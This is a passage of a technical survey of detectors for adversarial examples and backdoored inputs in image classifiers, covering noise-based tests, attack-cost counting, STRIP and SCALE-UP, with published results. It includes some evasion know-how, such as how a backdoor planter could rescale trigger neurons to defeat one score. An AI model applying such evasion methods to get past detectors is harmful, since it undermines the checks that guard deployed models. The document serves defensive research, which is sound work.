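If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, $r$ is one third. This can reveal a weakened prediction even when the label stays the same. The detector repeats the measurement, for instance with 50 noisy copies, and summarises the results by 17 quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th in steps of five. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns to separate the quantiles of clean images from those of adversarial examples. Unlike feature squeezing, this training requires examples of at least one attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues treat the need for attack examples as one of the main differences between detectors.

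Huang and colleagues also retrained the network on noisy images so that its predictions on clean images would be steadier. With this retraining and a 5% false positive rate, their detector caught 98.7% of C&W examples, 99.8% of DeepFool examples, and 77.2% of FGSM examples with an $L_2$ size of 0.05 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it caught every C&W and DeepFool example and 87.2% of FGSM examples with an $L_2$ size of 2.

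Without retraining, the detection rate for C&W on CIFAR-10 was only about 77%. Much of the separation therefore came from making clean images more stable through retraining, which lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The noise test had an AUROC of 0.919 against BIM on ImageNet without retraining. Huang and colleagues measured 0.461 for feature squeezing, slightly worse than chance, although they used a single squeezer and a different network from Xu and colleagues. On MNIST, feature squeezing did slightly better than the noise test, at 0.997 against 0.986. The noise test also carried over fairly well between attacks. After training on BIM alone, it caught 95% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10.

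### Looking at where the noise pushes the prediction

Some adversarial examples are not especially close to the boundary. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary. The average $L_2$ distance was 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for clean images. PGD used its full perturbation budget instead of stopping early, and it typically crossed the boundary 43% of the way along its path. A detector that treated small margins as the only sign of an attack would have rated the clean images as more suspicious, on average, than the adversarial ones.

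Roth and colleagues found a clue in the direction of the change. Noise added to an adversarial example tends to push the prediction back towards the true class, while noise added to a clean image has no such consistent effect. Let $f_z(x)$ be the network's raw score for class $z$, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and let $y$ be the predicted class. The log-odds of $z$ against $y$ are $f_z(x)-f_y(x)$, and noise shifts them by

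$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

Some shifts are normal. A noisy photograph of a dog may look a little more like a cat but hardly more like a truck. The test therefore standardises the shift separately for every pair of classes, using the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ from clean training images of class $y$:

$$\bar g_{y,z}(x)=\frac{\mathbf{E}_\eta[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)]-\mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}$$

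The test flags the image if the standardised shift $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for any other class $z$. Suppose noise raises the cat-against-dog log-odds of clean dog images by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If it raises the log-odds of a suspicious image classified as "dog" by 2.1, the standardised shift is $(2.1-0.5)/0.4=4$. With a threshold of 3, the test would flag the image and suggest "cat" as its true label.

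Roth and colleagues used uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several sizes, with 256 noisy copies for each combination of type and size, and took a majority vote. The best single combination did nearly as well as the vote and was about ten times faster.

| Dataset and network | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD, up to 8/255 per pixel | 99.1% | 0.2% |
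| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | PGD, up to 8/255 per pixel | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | C&W, $L_2$ | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | PGD, up to 2/255 per pixel | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

The test detected PGD attacks much better than feature squeezing detected the similar BIM attacks. Feature squeezing caught only 55% of BIM attacks on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet, with more false alarms. But it did better than the test against $L_2$ C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, catching all of them at about the same false positive rate. Roth and colleagues calibrated their test on $L_\infty$ attacks and expect it would do better here if calibrated on $L_2$ attacks. The test can also correct predictions. A second classifier, trained on the standardised shifts, raised the wide network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%. However, the attacks in the table were not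 designed to evade the test, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later attacks with a custom objective exposed flaws in it.

Counting label changes would have worked much less well for Roth and colleagues, because as they added noise, the average probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class but never became the highest.

### Taking a vote around the image

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, draw 1,000 random points from a small cube centred on the input, classify each one and return the most common label. The cube contains every image whose pixels all lie within $r$ of the original's. To choose $r$, the defender increases it in steps of 0.01 and stops just before accuracy on clean validation images falls below the network's normal level. This gave $r=0.3$ for MNIST and $r=0.02$ for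 CIFAR-10.

The vote left test accuracy unchanged at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. It cut the success rate of targeted $L_2$ C&W attacks from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Untargeted C&W attacks, which aim for any wrong label, still succeeded 19% and 16% of the time. The method corrects labels rather than flagging inputs, so it has no detection or false positive rates. A defender could turn it into a detector by flagging images whose voted label differs from the network's ordinary label.

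Near a flat boundary, the wrong label would win the vote, so the vote's success supports He and colleagues' finding that the true class surrounds C&W examples in most directions. The noise is also larger than the attack's perturbation. A random point in the CIFAR-10 cube lies about $0.02/\sqrt3\times\sqrt{3072}=0.64$ from the centre in $L_2$, while the average targeted C&W perturbation was 0.19 long.

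As with feature squeezing, the simpler attacks succeeded more often. Targeted BIM and the $L_\infty$ version of C&W changed CIFAR-10 pixels by similar amounts, 0.008 and 0.007, but BIM succeeded against the vote 29% of the time and C&W only 2.7%. Untargeted FGSM still succeeded every time. How far a perturbation moves the input past the decision boundary, and in which direction, probably matters more than the perturbation's overall size.

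### How much noise to add

More noise undoes more attacks, but it also disturbs more clean images, so the defender must raise the threshold to keep false alarms down. The bit-depth results of Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 illustrate this tradeoff. Each row uses one squeezer alone, with a threshold set for a false positive rate of about 5%.

| Colour bits | Threshold | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
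| 5 | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 1.7822 | 40.9% |
| 2 | 1.9967 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1.9997 | 1.3% |

At one or two bits, so many clean images change class that the threshold is almost at the maximum score of 2, and hardly any attack can exceed it. The same happens with the median filter, where a 2-by-2 window detected 83.6% of the attacks but a 3-by-3 window detected only 48.6%.

Huang and colleagues derived a rule for Gaussian noise. They assume a flat boundary that passes through the clean image at right angles to the attacker's perturbation $\delta$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then carries an adversarial example all the way back with probability $\Phi(-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. If this probability is at least $1/m$, at least one of $m$ noisy copies crosses the boundary with a probability of at least $1-1/e$, or 63%. For 50 copies the condition becomes

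$$\|\delta\|_2\le 2.05\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, the limit is about 0.10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, detection stayed reliable for perturbations up to about that size, then declined steadily as they grew. The argument is too rough to explain such a close match. One crossing in 50 would barely change the detector's features, which exclude the highest and lowest tenth of the measurements. The assumption about the boundary is also pessimistic, since much less noise can undo an attack that stops just past the boundary. This may be why the detector caught nearly all C&W examples with an average perturbation length of 0.29.

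A May 2026 study tested the same trade-off on a related problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, try to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. They start from an existing score that is high for familiar inputs, and compute it on 25 noisy copies. Their method, ROSS, combines the median $M$ of these scores with their median absolute deviation $D$, which measures how much they vary:

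$$S=\min(S_{95},M)+\max(0,M-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{D}\right)$$

Here $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the stability bonus. An input gets this bonus only if its median score is above $S_{95}$, because some very strange images have low scores that barely change under noise.

The attacker uses PGD to make unfamiliar images score as familiar. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, for increasingly large pixel changes.

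| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

The smallest noise level works best without an attack. Under the strongest attack, its AUROC falls to 0.189, so the detector usually ranks an attacked unfamiliar image as more familiar than a genuinely familiar one. The best noise level rises with the strength of the attack, to 0.05 at 2/255 and 0.1 for stronger attacks. Stoica and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a compromise and describe the largest noise level as improving robustness. At that largest level, AUROC drops little under attack mainly because it was already low, and an AUROC of 0.505 is about chance. Even the recommended level reaches only 0.543 against the strongest attack.

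One response is to choose the noise separately for each image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, study defences that add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove both the noise and any adversarial perturbation. With the usual fixed noise level, some attacks survived, while other images lost so much detail that the network misclassified them. For example, the network labelled an image of a dog "frog" after the standard 100 steps of noise, but labelled it correctly after 60. Sun and colleagues use a second network to estimate how far each image is from clean data, and add more noise to images that are further away. This improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Their method cleans images rather than flagging them, but a detector with one fixed noise level has the same problem.

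### Detectors and attacks since 2025

Clean and adversarial inputs also differ in stability on newer models. *GapAttack* (2026) examines ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and sound as lists of numbers in a shared space. The paper measures stability as the average cosine similarity between the representation of an input and those of randomly transformed copies, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Under random shifts, rotations and similar distortions, clean inputs averaged 0.91, while inputs from two attacks averaged 0.32 and 0.23. Neither attack was designed to produce stable inputs. A 2025 survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, reports that random transformations work well against weak attacks but less well against sophisticated ones.

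Feature squeezing is now used mostly as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its own method with a version of feature squeezing that uses only the 2-by-2 median filter and sets the threshold for a 20% false positive rate, four times the rate Xu and colleagues aimed for.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and finds that adversarial examples are more sensitive to this masking than clean images are. *AEGIS* (2026) criticises most transformation-based detectors for relying on too few measures of instability.

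*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) records how several detectors of AI-generated images respond to transformations such as random cropping, and uses these responses to look for attacks on the detectors. Single responses were weak signals of an attack and sometimes worse than chance, scoring from 0.338 to 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that combined 24 responses scored 0.981.

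The same experiments showed that saving an image again as a JPEG at quality 50, 70 or 80 produced almost the same pattern of responses as an attack, with a cosine similarity above 0.92. Moderate Gaussian noise was easier to tell apart from an attack, with a similarity of 0.682. People compress images all the time, so a detector of this kind would raise many false alarms on ordinary uploads. The researchers then looked in the networks' internal features for a signal that would avoid these false alarms.

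It is unclear whether better classifiers will make these tests more reliable. Roth and colleagues found that detection seemed to improve with more complex networks, and the sliding-mask study predicts that its signal will become clearer as classifiers improve. But when Stoica and colleagues used instability alone to detect unfamiliar inputs, it failed on harder datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.70 on CIFAR-10, but 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.38 on ImageNet, where familiar images were usually less stable than unfamiliar ones.

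## Can an input be judged by how hard it is to attack?

Random noise rarely follows the shortest route to the decision boundary, whereas an adversarial attack searches for that route. A defender can therefore attack each incoming input and count the steps until its label changes. Attack as Detection (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) flags an input as adversarial if this count is unusually low. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for adversarial examples alone, and the 2024 version extends it to backdoored inputs.

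### Counting the steps

The main attack in the detector is BIM, which changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount $a$ per step. If the label changes at step $k$, no pixel has moved by more than $ka$, so

$$\rho_\infty(x)\le ka$$

For example, if the count is 12 with steps of 0.005, the $L_\infty$ margin is at most 0.06. The true margin may be smaller, because another attack might find a closer part of the boundary. The count also takes much less computation than a CLEVER score.

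*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every such problem efficiently. In experiments, however, the best heuristic attacks estimated an input's distance to the decision boundary very reliably. The paper also proposes a defence called Counter Attack, which checks an input's robustness by attacking it.

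Not every attack gives a useful step count. FGSM always takes one step, so its count is the same for clean and adversarial images. BIM would have the same problem if it ran for a fixed number of steps, so Zhao and colleagues stop it as soon as the label changes. They compared eight attacks by running time on MNIST. The average times for clean and adversarial images differed clearly with BIM ($p\approx2\times10^{-31}$) but not with an $L_2$ version of FGSM ($p=0.82$). C&W's running times were unstable because it searches repeatedly for a smaller perturbation and may stop when progress stalls.

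They kept BIM, an $L_2$ version of BIM, JSMA and a decision-based attack that needs only the predicted labels. JSMA targets the second-ranked class, while the others succeed with any new label. The detectors count steps instead of seconds because running time depends on the hardware.

### Setting the threshold

The simpler detector needs only clean images. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their attack costs, then converts the cost $c(x)$ of a new input into a z-score:

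$$z(x)=\frac{c(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Zhao and colleagues flag the input if $z(x)<-1.28$, a value that 10% of a normal distribution falls below. If clean images need 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 20, the cut-off is 34.4 steps. When the step counts are far from normally distributed, the defender can transform them to be closer to normal before setting the threshold. The combined detector runs all four attacks and flags an input if at least two of them give a suspiciously low count.

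The other detector uses both clean and adversarial images. It scores how hard 1,000 of each are to attack, finds the 100 scores closest to the new input's, and flags the input if most of them belong to adversarial images. Its combined version compares four scores per image, one for each attack. In the tests, its adversarial training images came from the same attacks that it then had to detect, an advantage that a real defender may not have.

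### How well the count detects adversarial examples

The table gives the AUROC for BIM step counts. Each row is a different network.

| Dataset and test accuracy | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 0.992 | 0.992 | Not tested | 1.000 |
| MNIST, 98.3% | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.3% | 0.712 | 0.955 | Not tested | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, 90.5% | 0.899 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.918 |
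| CIFAR-10, 96.2% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet, 77.4% | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.973 |

The weak result, an AUROC of 0.712, comes from FGSM on the least accurate CIFAR-10 network. Zhao and colleagues blame poor training, which made clean images so easy to attack that they took about as little effort as FGSM examples. But the detector reached 0.998 against C&W on the same network, so poor training can't be the whole explanation. C&W stops close to the decision boundary, while this FGSM attack changed pixels by the full 0.05 and could go well past it. The detector probably failed because clean images were close to the boundary and FGSM examples were relatively far from it.

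With the same FGSM step size, the AUROC was 0.899 on the 90.5% network. The AUROC of 0.998 on the best network is harder to compare because that test used an $L_2$ version of FGSM with a different step size.

The combined z-score detector caught 95.7% to 100% of adversarial examples on MNIST, depending on the attack, with a 5.2% false positive rate. On ImageNet it caught 96.4% to 100%, with an 11.8% false positive rate. Detection was harder on CIFAR-10, where it caught 98% of JSMA and DeepFool examples but only 78.9% of C&W and 70.8% of FGSM examples, with a 9.8% false positive rate. The nearest-neighbour detector caught 89.9% of the C&W examples and 82.9% of the FGSM examples, and lowered the false positive rate to 7.6%.

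These false positive rates are too high for most services. On MNIST, a stricter threshold of $z<-1.96$ cut the false positive rate to 1.3%, but the average detection rate fell from 98.7% to 87.4%.

Large steps also make the score coarse. On ImageNet, BIM averaged four steps for clean images and one for adversarial examples, and the threshold was two. JSMA, which changes the image in smaller increments, averaged 67 steps for clean images and 6 for adversarial examples. It also had a higher AUROC than BIM against three of the four ImageNet attacks.

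### A different score for backdoored inputs

If backdoored inputs are unusually stable, a defender could run the same attack and flag high counts. The suspicious inputs would then be the slowest to check. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by running only two steps of BIM and then reading the outputs $h_i^{(2)}$ of the neurons in one hidden layer. The score is the largest output:

$$M(x)=\max_i h_i^{(2)}$$

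A strong trigger should leave at least one neuron highly active even after the attack has begun to weaken the prediction. The defender sets the threshold by ranking the scores of clean images. With 1,000 clean images and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The AUROC results below are for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored images in each test.

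| Backdoor | Trigger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.996 |
| ISSBA | Invisible noise that differs between images | 0.969 |
| TUAP | Optimised pattern, added to correctly labelled training images | 0.968 |
| PhysicalBA | Patch intended for physical objects | 0.966 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 0.910 |
| Average | | 0.962 |

Against BadNets, the detector caught 97.4% to 99.6% of backdoored images on three datasets at a 1% false positive rate. A defender with fewer clean images may not achieve that false positive rate. When Zhao and colleagues used only 100 clean traffic sign images to set the threshold, the rate was 3.6%.

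$M$ probably no longer measures robustness. For a ReLU neuron that responds to the trigger, dividing the incoming weights and bias by 100 makes its output 100 times smaller. Multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The network's output for every possible input is also unchanged, so each input's margin and the difficulty of attacking it stay the same, but $M$ can fall sharply. Someone planting a backdoor could rescale only the trigger neurons this way, and a new threshold based on clean images would not correct for it.

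Zhao and colleagues make similar objections when they choose a score for adversarial examples. They reject hidden-neuron values partly because an attacker can control them, and they point out that a network's raw outputs can grow a hundredfold without its predictions becoming more robust. They do not report $M$ with zero attack steps, a result that would show whether the attack contributes anything.

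Activation clustering is an older method that groups inputs by hidden-layer activity without attacking them. It averaged 0.919 on the same five backdoors and scored 1.0 on ISSBA, though unlike Attack as Detection, it needed examples of backdoored inputs. Its results suggest that hidden-layer activity may already contain much of the signal before any attack. So while the high AUROCs for $M$ are good evidence that the detector works on these backdoors, they are weak evidence that backdoored inputs are harder to attack.

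### Estimating distance in images, graphs and speech

MDTD, the Multi-Domain Trojan Detector of Rajabi and colleagues, tests that idea more directly. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) It estimates the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label and flags inputs that need an unusually large one. Defenders can make this estimate with FGSM or BIM if they have access to the model's weights. If they see only its labels, they can use HopSkipJump, which works out a direction of attack from repeated queries.

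FGSM can work here because its step size isn't fixed. *A Multi-Domain Trojan Detector for Deep Neural Networks* (Asokraj, 2023) explains that the defender starts with a small step and enlarges it until the label changes. The length of the final step estimates the distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an $L_2$ length of $0.01\times\sqrt{3072}=0.55$. BIM usually finds a shorter route because it recalculates the direction at every step, whereas FGSM searches along a single straight line.

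The defender then estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distances for clean inputs, using 500 images in the main experiments. MDTD flags an input whose estimated distance $d$ satisfies

$$|d-\mu|>\alpha\sigma$$

For graphs and speech, Rajabi and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 15%, which gives $\alpha=1.44$ if clean distances follow a normal distribution. Because of the absolute value, MDTD can also flag inputs unusually close to the boundary, but only if the distances of clean inputs vary little. If their mean and standard deviation were both 0.3, the lower threshold would be negative, so no input could be flagged for being too close.

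The table shows true positive rates with false positive rates in brackets, using BIM to estimate distance.

| Dataset | BadNets white square | Blended | Invisible $L_2$ trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% (4.0%) | 100% (3.6%) | 99.9% (5.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% (16.6%) | 97.2% (13.6%) | 95.4% (13.8%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 88.5% (8.8%) | 78.9% (13.4%) | 66.1% (15.4%) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.6% (13.6%) | 88.8% (10.2%) | 90.7% (17.4%) |
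| Flower102 | 4.4% (13.2%) | 82.6% (15.0%) | 58.9% (13.0%) |

MDTD did best on the three other triggers: a picture of a coffee mug, a multicoloured square and a watermark. It caught at least 98.4% of the images with these triggers on every dataset. It did worst on flower images with a white square, which it flagged less often than clean flower images. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers resemble the trigger.

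Wide variation in radius among clean flowers may also matter. In the separate measurements with random noise, the average radius of flowers with the white square was only 0.87 standard deviations above the mean for clean flowers. But measurements with noise don't always match results from attacks. Traffic signs with the invisible trigger had a smaller average radius than clean signs under noise, yet MDTD still caught 66.1% of them.

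Rajabi and colleagues summarise their results with a score they call $F_1$, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of clean inputs that pass. A detector that catches every backdoored image but flags 15% of clean ones scores 0.92, so a detector can score high despite many false alarms.

MDTD also works on graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. The trigger is a small group of nodes and links, and the defender perturbs the numbers that describe each node. With BIM, MDTD caught 96.3% of backdoored graphs in a set of molecules tested against HIV and all of them in three other datasets. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 12.9%. In a dataset of potentially toxic compounds, MDTD caught all of the backdoored graphs with BIM but only 25.1% with FGSM.

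Speech was harder for MDTD. On recordings of ten spoken commands, its false positive rate was 20% to 22%, above the 15% target. The published scores imply that it caught about 82% of backdoored recordings.

### Are clean images easy or hard to attack?

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, expect clean images to be easy to attack, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues expect. They cite theoretical arguments that in high-dimensional spaces most natural images lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier. Random noise seldom moves an image into the nearby regions with a wrong label, but an attack does so quickly. A clean image should therefore keep its label under random noise but lose it after only a few attack steps.

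The detector rejects an image if Gaussian noise changes its class probabilities too much. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to move it into a randomly chosen class or out of its current class. The step tests are meant to catch attackers who pass the noise test by moving the image deeper into the wrong class, farther from the decision boundary.

Yu and colleagues found that counting steps to a random class did not distinguish ordinary adversarial examples from clean images, but the noise test did. Against attackers unaware of the detector, the combined tests caught 97.6% of PGD and 98.1% of C&W examples on ImageNet at a 5% false positive rate, when pixels could change by up to 0.03. With changes of up to 0.1, detection fell to 89.6% for PGD and 57.0% for C&W.

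Zhao and colleagues found that clean ImageNet images took more steps to attack than adversarial ones. Both teams used ResNet-101, so neither the dataset nor the architecture explains the disagreement. One reason for it is the class that the attack aims for. An adversarial example is close to the boundary it has just crossed, so an attack that accepts any new label can go straight back across it. But the example may be about as far from a random class as a clean image is. The CLEVER measurements on MNIST fit this explanation, since C&W examples were far closer than clean digits to the nearest other class but only somewhat closer to the least likely one.

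An adversarial example, like a backdoored input, can have a larger margin than its clean version only if the perturbation is more than twice as long as the clean margin. Suppose a clean image has an $L_\infty$ margin of 0.004. DeepFool's 2% overshoot leaves the adversarial example about 0.00008 past the boundary, where Zhao and colleagues' test should catch it. An attacker who can change pixels by 0.03 could place the adversarial example up to 0.026 from the boundary. At that distance, the clean image would be easier to attack. Roth and colleagues observed this reversal with PGD on CIFAR-10.

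Larger clean images seem easier to attack. Using the same detection settings throughout, Zhao and colleagues found that BIM needed an average of 148 steps for clean MNIST images, 65 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The networks also differed, so image size may not be the only cause. Yu and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 violates both assumptions behind their detector. Its images are relatively far from the decision boundary, and their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for ResNet-101 on ImageNet. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

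The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of robustness. Changing an input's label to whichever other class is easiest never requires a larger perturbation than changing it to one particular class. Yet for clean ImageNet images, Yu and colleagues' attack took 4.5 seconds on average when it accepted any new label, and only 0.4 seconds when it aimed for a random class. This is probably because of the shape of the loss. If the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9999, the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores starts about 10,000 times smaller for moving away from that class than for moving towards an unlikely one. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely move at first. BIM avoids this by using only the gradient's sign, so its step counts are easier to compare between images.

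A defender who doesn't know how far an attacker will move an image could flag images with very low or very high counts. Flagging high counts could also catch backdoored inputs, although Yu and colleagues did not test any. But if the counts for clean images vary widely, such a detector will either raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. Yu and colleagues report that their measurements varied too much for thresholds to separate clean and adversarial images completely.

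### The cost of attacking every input

Each step of BIM or JSMA requires one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute gradients. The table gives approximate times per image. For the two counting methods, these are the average number of steps or queries multiplied by the time per step or query. The studies may have used different hardware.

| Method and input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
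|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, one image | 450 s | 1,150 s | Not reported |
| BIM count, clean image | 0.31 s | 1.0 s | 0.07 s |
| BIM count, adversarial example | 0.03 s | 0.22 s | 0.02 s |
| Label-only attack count, clean image | 3.5 s | 32 s | 44 s |
| Yu and colleagues' combined tests, clean image | Not tested | 5.6 s | 5.0 s |

BIM is roughly a thousand times faster than CLEVER, but clean images take longer to check than adversarial ones, and most incoming images are clean. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping the attack once the count reaches the threshold, which saves time without changing any decision because the image has already passed. Stopping early doesn't help a detector that looks for unusually high counts, since the attack must continue beyond the range of most clean images. Their two-step backdoor score takes about 0.05 seconds per image.

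Keeping the model's weights private makes checking an input much slower. On ImageNet, the label-only attack takes about 600 times as long as BIM to check a clean image.

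## Do backdoored images keep their label when clean images lose theirs?

Laying one photograph over another usually confuses a classifier, but if one of the two carries a trigger, a backdoored model may still predict the attacker's class. Three detectors, STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, look for this abnormal stability by making a large, crude change to the image or the model and checking whether the prediction stays the same. This takes far less work than searching for the decision boundary. A fourth detector, TeCo, looks for a label that stays the same under some kinds of image corruption but changes quickly under others.

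| Method | What it changes | Suspicious result | Access to the model | Clean images needed | Extra network runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blends the input with clean images | Confident predictions | Class probabilities | A small set | 100, or as few as 10 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplies the pixel values | Label survives | Labels only | None, or 100 per class | 5 |
| TeCo | Adds 15 kinds of damage | Label survives some kinds but not others | Labels only | None | Up to 75 |
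| IBD-PSC | Multiplies some of the model's parameters | Confidence stays high | Weights | 100, with labels | 5 |

### Blending the input with clean images

An ordinary trigger works on almost any image, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this in *STRIP* to detect the trigger. In their MNIST example, a small square in the bottom right corner makes a backdoored model classify any digit as 7. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied widely. When they did the same to an 8 with the square, the model predicted 7 every time.

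STRIP makes $N$ blended copies $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of the input, each with a different clean image, and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i F(x_n)_i\,\log_2 F(x_n)_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one class all the probability, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. A low average entropy is therefore suspicious. The table shows an example with three blended copies each of a clean image and a backdoored one, using invented probabilities for three classes and zero for the rest.

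| Copy | Clean image | Entropy | Backdoored image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 1.31 | | 0.20 |

As with attack cost, the defender treats the clean images' scores as normally distributed and sets the threshold from their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a false rejection rate (another name for the false positive rate) of 1%, the threshold is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27, though Gao and colleagues report 0.28. At that threshold, STRIP would flag the backdoored image in the example and pass the clean one.

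The assumption that the entropy of clean inputs is normally distributed fails at very low false positive rates. On MNIST, a target rate of 0.05% gave a negative entropy threshold. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP would never have flagged any input.

The formula also doesn't quite match the idea behind it, because it measures how unsure the model is about each copy and ignores whether the copies get different labels. Suppose the model labelled four blended copies of a clean photograph cat, ship, frog and truck, each with 99% confidence. The average entropy would be only about 0.1, so STRIP would flag the photograph at the CIFAR-10 threshold even though every label was different. The method works because blending usually makes a model unsure as well as changing its answer.

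In each case, Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 backdoored images and made 100 blended copies of each. The false acceptance rate in the table is the share of backdoored images that pass as clean when the false positive rate is set to 1%.

| Dataset | Trigger | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.0235 | 0% |
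| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's headline miss rate of under 1% is an average, and the rate for the square trigger on MNIST is above 1%. Raising the false positive rate to 3% cut the miss rate for that trigger to 0.75%. MNIST may be harder because the model's predictions stay fairly confident even on blended clean digits. Their average entropy was only about 0.2, which leaves little room for a threshold below it.

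Gao and colleagues also report 0% for both kinds of error on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They found that the lowest entropy among the clean test images was higher than the highest among the backdoored ones, so a threshold between the two would have made no mistakes on those images. For the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the two values were 0.029 and about $8\times10^{-9}$. The gap was much narrower when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, with values of 0.0035 and 0.0024. Finding no misses among 2,000 images is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

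Blending alters the trigger as well as the rest of the image, so a backdoored image keeps its label only if the model still responds to a dimmed trigger mixed with other content. Gao and colleagues tested this further by making the small CIFAR-10 trigger 90% transparent before training the model on it. STRIP still missed only 0.1% of backdoored images at a 0.5% false positive rate.

Accuracy on clean images seems to matter too. On a shallow CIFAR-10 network with about 70% accuracy, STRIP missed 0.6% of backdoored images at a 1% false positive rate. It missed none on a deeper network with about 87% accuracy. Most of the missed images were harmless because the trigger had failed to produce the attacker's label.

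A defender can often use far fewer than 100 copies. Gao and colleagues suggest adding copies until the standard deviation of the clean entropies stabilizes. On GTSRB, 10 copies were enough to separate clean from backdoored images completely. Making and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP depends on a trigger that works on every image, and the STRIP paper acknowledges that the method is not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

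### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP needs only the model's labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, started from an earlier finding that making a trigger brighter does not weaken it and may even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any result above 1. The score is the share of these copies that keep the original label:

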